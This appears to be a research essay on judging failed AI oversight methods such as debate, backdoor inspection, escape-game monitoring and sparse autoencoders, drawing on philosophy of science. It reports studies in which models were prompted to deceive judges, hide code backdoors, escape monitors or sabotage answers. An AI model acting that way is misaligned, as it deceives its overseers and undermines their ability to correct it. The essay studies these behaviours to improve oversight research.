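Suppose a game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over an equally capable adversary, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. An overseer then has an even chance of winning against a model 400 points more capable. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer at each step is 200 points ahead in the game and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Splitting the gap into three steps would lower the total to about 56%. If the game gives overseers no advantage, adding an intermediate model lowers the chance of success from about 9% to about 6%.

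The estimates below are for a 400-point gap with the best number of steps. At that gap, people should prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

| Game | What greater general ability improved | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges, but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides, villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
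| Wargames | Monitors, with little change for the escaping AI | 9.4% |

Debate did best of the four games, as Elasky and colleagues note, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other three. On these figures, debate at a 400-point gap is barely better than chance.

The estimates are extrapolations. In their summary of the work, Engels and colleagues list models with ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no overseer in the experiments faced an adversary 400 points above it. Nobody ran the nested steps either. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue straight and that the steps are independent. The prediction of 10% for Backdoor Code depends heavily on this extrapolation. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers won only slightly more than half their games against the weakest inspectors, which looks like a success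 for oversight. The prediction is so low because attackers improved faster than inspectors did.

The success rates also fall further as the supervised system becomes stronger. The 10% figure is not a reliable forecast for code inspection. The results from the actual games are not good evidence that inspection works either, because they apply only to the gaps that the researchers tested.

### Reassuring results expire too

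Some null results are good news, such as a finding that stronger models are no better at deceiving their overseers. People seldom object that the models in such a study may have been too weak, although the objection applies as much as it does to disappointing results.

Engels and colleagues found three tasks on which more capable models did little or no better. More capable debaters did not win more often against the judge. The researchers expected this because the two debaters take opposite sides, so greater skill can help the honest one as much as the dishonest one. The result therefore doesn't show that stronger models are no better at making a false answer persuasive. In Wargames, more capable models were hardly better at escaping, but the models tended to choose similar strategies, and describing an escape to a narrator is very different from carrying one out. Stronger models also hid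 their backdoors no better than weaker ones, but a backdoor had to get past only automated tests and another model, and many would have been obvious to a person. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that they only prompted the models to be deceptive, whereas a model trained to deceive might do better.

Another encouraging result came from the mathematics experiments, where Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and then trained it as usual. It soon learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. Early in training its sabotage was clumsy, and it once wrote in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead might behave differently from one that had been told to. They also gave the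 critic a similar instruction and paired it with the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, but the proposer's answers still improved.

Qwen3-32B seemed immune to emergent misalignment until researchers changed the training data. A reassuring result about a model can therefore stop holding even when the model has not become more capable.

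The 2023 debate experiment with GPT-4 is the clearest test of whether people apply the argument consistently. GPT-4 argued poorly, which probably explains both the disappointing result, that debate didn't help judges, and the reassuring one, that GPT-4 seldom deceived them when it argued alone for a wrong answer. Anyone who dismisses the first result because GPT-4 was too weak has to dismiss the second too.

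## How can one tell a weak model from a method that does not work?

Researchers can test whether a null result came from a weak model. The five tests below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, and an early one sometimes makes the later ones unnecessary. Most of the examples are about debate, but the same sequence also works for self-critique and interpretability tools.

### Measure the ability without the method

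Before repeating the whole experiment, researchers can use the same questions to measure only the ability the model is thought to lack. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise advises evaluators to measure each component separately when what they want to measure has several.

In debate, the critic has to be better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking this before anyone uses debate to supply rewards. A weak critic could explain a null result if the critic does no better than the judge. But if the critic is clearly better and debate still fails, weakness is a poor explanation, and the problem lies in how the critic conveys what it knows or how the judge uses it.

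It helps to compare the judge's score after a debate with the score it would get by copying the critic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge is right 65% of the time alone and 66% after a debate, while the critic is right 85% of the time. The critic's information could have raised the judge's score by up to 20 points, but the judge used almost none of it.

A defender of the method may reply that the critic could spot errors but couldn't explain them. Explaining errors is a separate ability and needs its own test, for example by giving the judge explanations from people who know where the errors are. If those explanations don't help the judge either, a critic that explains errors better probably won't.

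Experiments often measure only one side, as Carro and colleagues did when they reported the judges' accuracy before the debate but not the debater's.

### Get the best out of the model first

A model may have an ability but seldom use it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) measured how often models ask for clarification when a request is vague. Four open models did so 0.8% to 2.0% of the time, and three closed frontier models 1.6% to 8.8%. Larger models did not consistently ask more often, so waiting for them would not have solved the problem. Prompting raised the rate, though the improvement soon levelled off. Reinforcement learning taught a 27-billion-parameter model to ask better questions without making it worse at other tasks. The paper concludes that, late in training, models had probably picked up a habit of answering directly.

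According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), research has found that elicitation can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* describes the measure behind such figures, the *compute-equivalent gain*. A technique with a gain of 10 helps as much as training the model with ten times the compute. A team that skips elicitation may therefore be testing a model closer to the previous generation.

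The amount of text a model may produce while working matters too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that frontier models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on 14-hour tasks. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a healthcare test, extra budget did not help, because every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

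Experimenters can raise the budget until the score stops improving. If the score is still rising when they stop, it is only a lower limit on the model's ability, and they shouldn't yet call the model weak. If it has levelled off, a larger budget is unlikely to change the result, although better prompts or training still might.

Fine-tuning is the most demanding form of elicitation, and it can also help to forecast what later models will do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which weak models score no better than chance and stronger ones suddenly improve. They described performance as

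performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's error in predicting text during its main training, so that a lower L means a more capable model. Performance stays at the floor B until L falls below the threshold E, then improves at a rate set by A. Fine-tuning on the task moved the threshold towards weaker models, and more data moved it further. The team fitted a curve to the way E depends on the amount of data D,

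E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants estimated from the results. Following the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt gave a prediction of when models would manage the task without fine-tuning. In some cases the prediction was accurate using only models trained with a quarter of the compute that success required.

The four main tasks had known answers, and the forecast extends only to four times the compute. But the approach still gives a defender of debate a specific test. They can fine-tune the old model to find flaws, confirm that it now beats the judge at this, and run the debate again. If debate starts to help, the missing ability was the obstacle. If it still doesn't, waiting for a model that finds flaws without fine-tuning is unlikely to change much.

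Researchers should put the same effort into the baseline, since a better judge prompt can raise the consultancy score and shrink debate's gain. Elasky and colleagues also tried their simpler prompt on one of the failed pairings. Debate's gain with gpt-oss was then −0.016 (p = 0.27), so at least that null result did not depend on a single prompt. Researchers also need to tune prompts on different questions from the ones they report, because elicitation can overfit, as the International Network warns.

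### Look for progress that the score hides

Suppose a critic has to get ten steps right to find a flaw, and the experimenters count only the flaws it finds. If the steps are independent, 80% accuracy per step gives 11% success overall, 90% gives 35%, and 95% gives 60%. A critic with 50% accuracy per step would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would probably have no successes on a test with 200 questions. Steady improvement in accuracy per step could therefore look like a complete lack of ability followed by a sudden jump.

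Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many so-called emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in large models, are illusions of this kind. In their simple model, a network with N parameters gets each token right with probability

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is positive and α is negative, so p rises smoothly with size. The chance of getting a whole answer of L tokens right is roughly p(N)^L, which can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p(N)), which falls gradually. Both scores describe the same outputs.

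They tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted wrong tokens instead, the same outputs showed gradual progress. With a larger set of questions, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had listed.

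Some jumps remain when the metric changes, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on two sets of exam questions using the probability they gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error in all the probabilities. Improvement still began only after training loss had fallen below a threshold. Snell and colleagues found the same on two benchmarks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as further exceptions. It also criticizes Schaeffer and colleagues' cutoff for jumps, because scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would not have counted as one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures changing abruptly together, which is hard to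 attribute to any one measure.

A continuous score does not guarantee a predictable trend. A later paper by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined multiple-choice tests, where a model has to prefer the right answer to specific wrong ones. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% once the calculation took the wrong options into account. Switching to the Brier score, which is also continuous, did not restore the relationship.

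The 2023 paper doesn't deny that real jumps can occur, so the disagreement is narrower than the word "mirage" suggests. When an oversight method fails, it makes sense to score the parts as well as the whole, for example by recording how many steps the critic checked correctly and how confident the judge was in the right answer. A judge whose confidence rises from 20% to 45% still gives the wrong verdict, so accuracy alone would miss the change.

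Gradual progress in these scores supports the claim that later models will have the missing ability, and shows how much more they need to improve. For example, a critic needs about 99% accuracy per step to complete ten steps 90% of the time. If the scores are flat, they could still improve suddenly, but the defender has no evidence that they will. Smooth progress also offers limited reassurance when the outcome is all-or-nothing, as when an inspector either finds a backdoor or misses it.

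### Give the baseline the stronger model too

The next test repeats the experiment at three or more levels of capability, with the same rules, questions and scoring. Two levels can't show a gain that rises and then falls, and a chance difference between them looks like a trend. The levels should be set by measured ability at the task rather than by release date, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks.

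Varying one participant at a time also helps. Carro and colleagues varied only the judge, so someone who defends the method by blaming the debater needs an experiment that compares three or more debaters with the same judge.

A fixed protocol can still allow different prompts for different models. The International Network says that scoring must always be comparable, but that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model can do. A fair compromise is to put equal effort into the prompts for each model and each arm. A token limit that was generous for the oldest model could also make a real improvement look smaller. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, newer models gained more from a higher limit, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

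The baseline has to get the stronger model as well. Say judges are right 60% of the time after a consultancy with the old model and 70% after a debate with the new one. That looks like a ten-point gain. If a consultancy with the new model would have given 69%, debate contributed one point and the model contributed nine. (These figures are invented too.)

Compute also needs to be matched, because a debate uses more of it than a consultancy. Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of extra compute on their programming problems by adding a second independent consultant. The score rose by a nonsignificant 0.021 with the larger Qwen pair and fell by 0.056 with the smaller one. Extra compute alone therefore does not explain debate's advantage with the larger pair.

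If the gain grows as the debater's measured ability grows, the original null result probably reflected a weak model. If ability grows and the gain stays near zero, the problem is more likely the method or the protocol. If ability hardly changes, the experiment shows little, because all the models may be below the threshold. Researchers should publish accuracy in both arms as well as the difference, because the gain can also grow when the baseline gets worse.

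### Cross the models with the protocols

When a method fails with an old model and later works with a new model and new rules, comparing the two results doesn't show which change mattered. AISI reports a similar difficulty in its work on cybersecurity agents, where it could not precisely separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. Running all four combinations of model and rules solves this problem. The table shows three invented examples of possible outcomes, in points of judge accuracy gained over the baseline.

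| Old model, old protocol | New model, old protocol | Old model, new protocol | New model, new protocol | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 12 | Mostly the protocol |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 12 | Mostly the model |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | The two together |

In the first row, the new protocol adds 9 points with the old model and 11 with the new one. The new model adds 1 point under the old protocol and 3 under the new one. Averaging each pair attributes 10 points of the 12-point total gain to the protocol and 2 to the model. The old null result still applies, since the new model nearly reproduces it under the old protocol. Someone who compared only the first and last columns could have attributed the whole gain to the stronger model.

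The second row shows a real expiry. In the third row, neither the new model nor the new protocol helps much alone. The *interaction*, the part of the gain that appears only when both are present, is 12 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 10 points. A defender could fairly say that the old model was too weak for the new protocol, but not that a better model would have made the old protocol work.

Such comparisons need large samples. With 400 independent judgements in each arm and accuracies near 60%, each gain has a standard error of about 3.5 points, as do the averaged effects of the protocol and the model. The interaction has a standard error of about 7 points. In the first row, the protocol's effect of 10 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but the model's effect of 2 points and the interaction of 2 points could be due to chance. This design requires 3,200 judgements if each combination of protocol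 and model has its own baseline, though two protocols can often share one.

Small experiments can mislead even when they are well designed. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested the same prompting styles on three generations of OpenAI models. With a weaker model, two structured prompts scored 5 and 7 points higher than a plain question. But each score came from about 100 questions, so the gains were only about five and seven more right answers, too few to reliably compare gains between generations.

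Khan and colleagues' pilot with GPT-4-32k came close to testing an old model under a new protocol. Running GPT-4-Turbo under the 2023 rules would have tested the other missing combination, a new model under the old protocol. Old models can become impossible to run, and even in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues could not query several of the models with claimed emergent abilities. If a study includes at least one model with downloadable weights, it is more likely that someone can run the missing combinations years later.

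### What a published null result should state

Later researchers can run these tests only if the original paper gives them enough to work with. It should state:

- The exact versions of the supervised model and the judge, with the accuracy of each on the test questions when working alone.
- The elicitation each received, including prompts, tools, training and token budget, and whether performance was still improving when the team stopped. The International Network asks evaluators to record what they changed in each round, why, and how the results moved.
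- The smallest gain the experiment could reliably detect, and how many tasks, scores and prompts the team tried. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks and about 40 scores, and with that much choice a few striking results will appear by luck.
- The ability the team thinks was missing, if it blames the model, and the separate measurement that supports this.
- The result that would prove the explanation wrong, with a level of ability and a size of gain.

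Such a statement can be short, as in this invented example: "With 1,200 judgements per arm, debate's gain over consultancy was 1 point (95% interval −3 to 5). Working alone, the critic classified 71% of solutions correctly and the judge 70%, and neither improved with a larger token budget. We think the critic was too weak. We expect a critic that beats this judge by 10 points on these questions to produce a gain of at least 5 points under the same rules. If the whole 95% interval for that gain is below 5 points, we were wrong."

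## When does "the models were too weak" become an excuse?

Most of those tests need new experiments, and people have to form an opinion before anyone runs them. A defender who blames weak models is asking for patience with a method that has so far failed. That may be fair. Scientists in every field explain away some failed predictions, and philosophers have argued for decades about when they should.

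### How scientists save a theory

In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where it should be, and astronomers found Neptune close to the predicted spot. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found that planet, and Einstein's theory eventually accounted for the orbit without one. Both explanations protected Newton's theory from a failed prediction, but astronomers could test each one by looking for the planet where it was supposed to be.

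The philosopher Karl Popper thought that this risk of failure is what makes a theory scientific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he admired Einstein because relativity had testable implications that could have proved it false. He thought the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler could only be confirmed. Popper did let scientists respond to a failed prediction by changing an *auxiliary hypothesis*, one of the background assumptions that connect a theory to a test. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, scientists who make such a change must aim for new predictions that could also prove false. An assumption that they add only to explain away a failed prediction is *ad hoc*.

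Blaming the model is a change of this kind. A test of debate assumes that the debaters can argue competently. When the test fails, a defender who blames the model continues to support debate as a method by rejecting that assumption.

The philosopher Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, argued that a single failed prediction is little reason to reject a theory, because every theory faces counterexamples from the start. He therefore judged successive versions of a theory together. A series of versions is *progressive* if each predicts more than the one before and some of the new predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if scientists merely reinterpret the theory to accommodate each failure. An extreme example would be a version of Newton's theory in which all bodies except seventeen obey its laws. The claim that debate works with all models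 except those tried so far would have the same fault.

Lakatos also discusses a case in which giving up would have been a mistake. The chemist William Prout held that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so atomic weights should be whole numbers. Jean Stas then measured the atomic weight of chlorine as 35.5. His result depended on the assumption that the known purification procedures yielded a single pure substance. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights of about 35 and 37, and Lakatos counts Prout's theory as the eventual winner. A defender who blamed the sample in Stas's day would have been right, but couldn't have shown it until someone learned to separate the two kinds.

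Even Popper, as Lakatos quotes him, admitted that some stubbornness is useful, because without it scientists would abandon theories before finding out how strong they were. Lakatos went further, saying that scientists should drop a theory only when they have a better one. But when the theory is about an oversight method such as debate, the lack of a better method is only a reason to keep studying it, not to rely on it.

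### When a theory has earned a defence

The psychologist Meehl (1990), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, asked when it is worth going to this much trouble. He wrote the logical form of a test as

(T + A_t + A_i + C_p + C_n) → (if O₁, then O₂)

In a test of debate, T is the claim that competition between debaters helps a judge. A_t stands for supporting theories, such as that the debaters can find flaws in an argument, and A_i for assumptions about the instruments, such as that the answer key is correct. C_p is the assumption that nothing else interferes, and C_n is the assumption that the experimenters ran the protocol as they described it. O₁ is the debate, and O₂ is the improved verdict. If the debate takes place and the verdicts don't improve, it follows only that at least one of T, A_t, A_i, C_p and C_n is false, so experimenters are free to blame A_t and keep T.

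Meehl thought this reasonable only if the theory already has "money in the bank", meaning a record of successful predictions. A prediction adds to that record if its success would be a very strange coincidence were the theory false. Correctly naming the five days on which it will rain next April would count for a great deal, and even a near miss would count for something, but predicting that it will rain at some point that month would count for nothing.

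Together, these ideas suggest what defenders should commit to when they blame the models:

1. Name the missing ability, and say whether the debater, the critic or the judge lacked it.
2. Before the next test, state the level of that ability at which the method should start to work.
3. Predict something new that would be surprising if the method were useless.
4. Accept a null result above that level as evidence against the method.

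Naming the ability tells other people what to look for, as Le Verrier's calculation of Neptune's position did. Stating the level and promising to accept failure follow from Popper's idea of intellectual honesty, which Lakatos summarized as specifying the conditions under which one would give up one's position. A defender who meets all four commitments may still be wrong, as Le Verrier was about Mercury.

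The new prediction can be about the original experiment rather than a future model, so anyone who has the old transcripts can check it immediately. Suppose a critic classified 60% of solutions correctly and debate showed no overall gain. If the critic's weakness caused this, judges should have beaten the baseline on that 60% and done worse than the baseline on the rest, with the two effects cancelling out. If judges did no better even where the critic was right, a more accurate critic would probably not have helped.

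Philosophers haven't agreed on what makes a hypothesis ad hoc. *Moving Too Fast* argues that earlier definitions failed and proposes that a hypothesis is ad hoc if scientists adopt it because of disconfirming evidence, even though it doesn't follow from the core of the theory, the auxiliary assumptions and the evidence taken together. By that standard, blaming weak models is easier to justify for debate than for sparse autoencoders. Debate depends on someone being able to find the flaw in a false argument, so if there is separate evidence that the debaters argued badly, the theory behind debate gives us reason to expect a failure. The theory behind sparse autoencoders gives no reason why they should miss a concept that a simple probe can find in the same model.

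### What each failure should cost

A defender who won't state a threshold can also avoid changing their mind, and some invented numbers show by how much. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a method works. If it is useless, a test gives a null result 95% of the time. The first test uses a weak model, on which even a working method would fail 80% of the time. The second model is stronger, and a working method would fail 50% of the time. With the third the figure is 20%. After each null result, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the method works:

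P(works after a null) = P × f / (P × f + (1 − P) × 0.95)

P is the probability before the test, and f is the chance that a working method would fail it. The table compares a defender who sets the three values of f in advance with one who says after every failure that the latest model was as inadequate as the first.

| | Chance that a working method fails, fixed in advance | Probability that the method works | Same chance, reset after each failure | Probability that the method works |
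|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | 40% | – | 40% |
| After the first null | 80% | 36% | 80% | 36% |
| After the second null | 50% | 23% | 80% | 32% |
| After the third null | 20% | 6% | 80% | 28% |

Both defenders saw the same three failures, but the one who keeps resetting the figure would need 14 to become as doubtful as the other is now. A defender who set the figure at 95% would not become more doubtful after any number of failures, because they would expect a working method to fail as often as a useless one.

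A defender who avoids a risky prediction also gets less support when the method succeeds, which is Meehl's point about rain in April. If the third test had shown a gain, the first defender's probability that the method works would have risen from 23% to about 83%, because a working method had an 80% chance of success and a useless one only 5%. The second defender had given a working method only a 20% chance, so the same result would have raised the probability from 32% to about 65%.

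Three null results are what one should expect if the method needs a model stronger than any of the three, but a defender has to allow for this possibility from the beginning. Suppose the original 40% is split evenly, with a 10% chance each that the method works from the first model onwards, from the second, from the third, or only from some later model. The method fails 20% of the time on models that are strong enough and 95% of the time on weaker ones, where it does no better than a useless method. After three null results, the chance that it works at all is about 17%, and nearly 14 of those percentage points come from the possibility that it works only from some later model.

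The odds that the method has a later threshold rather than being useless are still one to six, because the failures were equally likely either way. The defender can still hope that the method will work on a stronger model, but the probability is now 14%, down from 40%.

All these sums treat the three tests as independent. If every test used the same bad prompt, the second and third failures would add less evidence than the sums imply. A defender who can identify such a shared fault has a legitimate reason to discount the repeated failures.

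### Hidden moderators in psychology

Psychologists had a similar dispute when many published findings failed to replicate. Some blamed *hidden moderators*, which *It's time! Ten reasons to start replicating simulation studies* describes as features of the original study that matter for getting the same result but that its designers may not have consciously considered. Agee, Fourtassi and Monfils (2025), in *Social context as a source of variability in the psychological sciences*, list testing methods, laboratory environment and subjects' characteristics as possible sources of failed replications, citing Van Bavel and colleagues among others. Since no two studies are alike in every respect, a defender can offer this explanation for any failure.

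Many Labs 2, a large replication project, produced evidence on whether such differences usually matter. According to *Kinds of Replication*, its teams repeated studies of 28 findings with 125 samples, totalling 15,305 people in 36 countries, and only 15 of the findings replicated. If culture or the experimenters' skill explained the failures, an effect should have appeared in some places and not in others. For the most part, whether an effect replicated depended little on the laboratory or sample. Effect sizes varied somewhat, mainly among the larger effects. *Kinds of Replication* also describes an analysis of 68 effects from similar multi-laboratory projects, most of which varied little or not at all in size.

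*Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* tested the hidden-moderator explanation another way, by checking whether other teams had more success with findings that the original researchers had already replicated under varied conditions. If hidden moderators were the main problem, they should have, because an effect that survives such changes should depend less on unknown details. The analysis favoured the view that the earlier replications made no difference in social psychology, but it was inconclusive for cognitive psychology.

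An appeal to a hidden moderator is stronger when existing theory implies that the moderator matters, because the theory limits which moderators the defender may choose. *Replication Requires Psychological Rather than Statistical Hypotheses* concedes that the moderators defenders suggest, such as testing people in cubicles, can look trivial. It then defends one finding, that moving the eyes helps people to recall words, against a failed replication. It argues that the relevant variables could have been derived in advance from prominent theories in the field. Someone who derives the moderator only after the failure still needs a new experiment to show that it matters.

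The comparison with AI partly supports those who blame weak models, because a model's capability is much more likely to affect a result than a laboratory's location is. Khan and colleagues, for instance, found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. However, psychologists could test people in 36 countries at the same time, while nobody can test next year's models. Blaming weak models therefore always leaves an untested case, so it is even more important to set a threshold.

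### Two explanations of debate's failures

Supporters of debate have some grounds for blaming failed tests on weak models. Michael and colleagues forecast that better AI systems would raise accuracy with debate and lower it with consultancy, and Khan and colleagues' results bore this out. Improvement with debate alone would have been unremarkable, because stronger models do most things better. A simultaneous decline with consultancy was harder to expect without some theory of why competition matters. This evidence covers only reading tasks with a hidden text, since both studies used them.

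Radhakrishnan gave a much less specific explanation of his own null result, which was that the models of 2023 were probably not capable enough. He didn't say which ability they lacked or how much of it a model would need, and the only prediction that follows from his explanation is that results might improve.

In fairness, he was writing an informal update on unfinished work, and he presented the explanation as a guess. He also proposed experiments that could have counted against debate, including one that assumes the models are already scheming against their overseers. He named another obstacle too, and thought the most important next step was to train on more tasks and more data.

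Radhakrishnan's remark was too vague for later evidence to confirm or refute. Arnesen and colleagues found the link between training and accuracy that had been missing, using a small debater and a strong judge. Their result counts against him if he meant that the debaters were too weak, but fits if he meant that the judges were. It would have been more useful to say that Claude 2 was too poor a judge to tell a good argument from a merely fluent one, and to specify how to measure that ability and at what level the link should appear.

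Elasky and colleagues' two conditions, a better critic and a judge that checks, come much closer to meeting the four commitments. Researchers can measure both before a debate begins. If debate brought no benefit when both held, that would be strong evidence against the account.

It doesn't yet have a threshold, and the team arrived at it after seeing which of their five pairings succeeded. The condition about checking could also become an excuse. If debate fails with a good critic, a defender can always look through the transcripts and decide that the judge didn't check carefully enough. To prevent this, someone would have to use a separate set of questions to measure how often the judge checks, and publish the figure before the main test.

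### The case of sparse autoencoders

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have mostly changed something other than the language model, and Lakatos's standard helps compare these changes. The argument for larger dictionaries implied that they would detect concepts better, but they hardly did. The Matryoshka design was meant to reduce splitting and absorption, and it did, so that change was progressive by that standard.

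The proposal by Peng and colleagues to use sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts is harder to classify. It explains why the method lost at detection and implies that it should win on new discovery tasks. But a critic could call the proposal a retreat, since its supporters concluded that detection was the wrong task after the method had lost at it. Whether the proposal is progressive depends on how the method does on the new tasks. Its supporters should choose those tasks, and the simpler methods to compare, before they know the results.

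Critics can also question what counts as a success. Korznikov and colleagues found features that matched human concepts even with a random decoder, so such a match is very weak evidence for a method, although it looks like the kind of coincidence Meehl had in mind. Anthropic's study of rhyming provided stronger evidence, because changing the activations changed the text, which would be surprising if the "rabbit" feature meant nothing.

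Lakatos's rule is to keep a theory until a better one appears. By that rule, sparse autoencoders should already be abandoned for detecting known concepts, because linear probes do it at least as well and are much simpler. Debate has no equally clear replacement, although two separate consultancies did nearly as well as debate in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment.

### A convenient conclusion for developers

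The belief that safety methods need strong models is also an argument for building such models, so it matters outside research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that many safety methods, such as debate and Constitutional AI, "can only work on large models". (In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.) This is one of four reasons the company gives for doing safety research on *frontier* (most advanced) models. It also expects the most serious problems to arise only in models near human level, wants to see how methods change with scale, and thinks that convincing evidence of danger will have to come from large models. Anthropic says the need for such research is a major reason the company exists.

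As applied to debate, the claim now looks too strong, because Arnesen and colleagues' small debater succeeded. A supporter could answer that the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, that the debater had learned partly from GPT-4's debates, and that a small model from 2024 may be more capable than much larger ones from a few years earlier. These points are reasonable, but they change the claim from one about "large models" to a much vaguer one about capability somewhere in the experiment.

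Anthropic's interest in the conclusion doesn't make it false. The company openly says that research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. People who want AI development to slow down also have an interest, in showing that researchers can do without new models. Such interests justify asking for the threshold in writing, and preferably having someone without a stake in the answer run the test.

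Anthropic has a particular reason to want someone to decide in advance which failures, on which models, would justify sounding the alarm. The company considers a pessimistic scenario in which making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible. It writes that the failure of its safety techniques would be a key indicator of this problem, and that its role would then be to sound the alarm. Without criteria set in advance, researchers could attribute every failure to the weakness of current models, and no failure would ever lead to an alarm.

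A 2026 analysis tried to measure how much safety research depends on frontier models. It started with 521 papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 of them on whether the central result needed a frontier model. The other 44 gave too little evidence to score.

| What the central result needed | All 477 | The 96 most cited for their age |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
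| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier models | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only a small share of the work in every subfield needed frontier models. The share was highest in control and monitoring, at 8.9%, which makes sense because a model too weak to subvert its supervision is of little use for testing that supervision. In interpretability, 86.5% of the work fell into the first row.

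Having a model do the scoring is a weakness. The author scored only ten papers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on five of them. All five disagreements were by a single step, though, and none involved the frontier category. The author also had GPT-5.6 Sol score a random sample of 100 papers under instructions that leaned towards finding dependence on frontier models, and it still put only 5% in that category. So the small share in the last row is fairly reliable, but the boundary between the other two rows is not.

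A larger problem is that the collection leaves out unpublished work. Researchers tend to publish what worked, and they choose projects that suit the models they have. If a hundred teams tested new methods on modest models, and thirty of the methods failed only because the models were too weak, most of those thirty failures would never be published. The published record would then consist largely of methods for which modest models were good enough. The missing work also includes unpublished research inside AI companies, which probably depends most on frontier models.

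The analysis also measures how much work depended on the frontier models of its time, which is different from how much it depended on capability. A model well behind the frontier in 2025 would have been ahead of it a few years earlier. The share of work that needed no help from stronger models fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, after capable chat models had arrived, and has changed little since. This is compatible with many methods needing a minimum level of capability that ordinary models have now reached.

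Early models may therefore still have been too weak, but the figures weaken the argument that safety researchers need someone to keep pushing the frontier. They suggest that researchers can often do the work a little later, once the necessary capability has become common.

### When everything improves with scale

Predicting that a method will work better with stronger models is also easier to get right than it sounds. Meehl complained of a similar problem in psychology, which he called the *crud factor*. With enough data, almost every variable is correlated with every other. In one pool of 550 personality questions, men and women differed significantly on all but 43, although the designers had included fewer than a tenth of the questions with that difference in mind. Predicting only that there will be some difference is therefore a very weak test of a theory.

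General capability plays much the same role in AI. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave 24 base models (which have not been trained to follow instructions) and 22 chat models ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined the results into a single capability score, which accounted for more than 70% of the variation between models and closely tracked the computation used in training. They then measured the correlation between this score and results on safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models always looked safer, and −1 that they always looked less safe.

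Among chat models, the correlation between capability and safety score averaged 0.80 on a set of ethics questions and was 0.77 on SafetyBench, a general safety test. It was only 0.29 on one test of social bias. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, it was −0.86, because more capable models know more and so score as less safe. Developers can therefore raise their scores on some safety tests just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* is named after the practice of presenting such gains in capability as progress in safety.

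Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks, but their objection also applies to oversight protocols. With a weak model, OpenTrust, the imaginary protocol in which a judge believes whatever the model says, would do no better than the judge alone. As models improved, it would become more accurate than the judge alone, and a defender could claim that it had failed only because the early models were too weak. By the usual measure the defender would be right, even though OpenTrust involves no oversight. When a method fails with weak models and succeeds with stronger ones, the success is evidence for the method only if the stronger models would have done worse without it.

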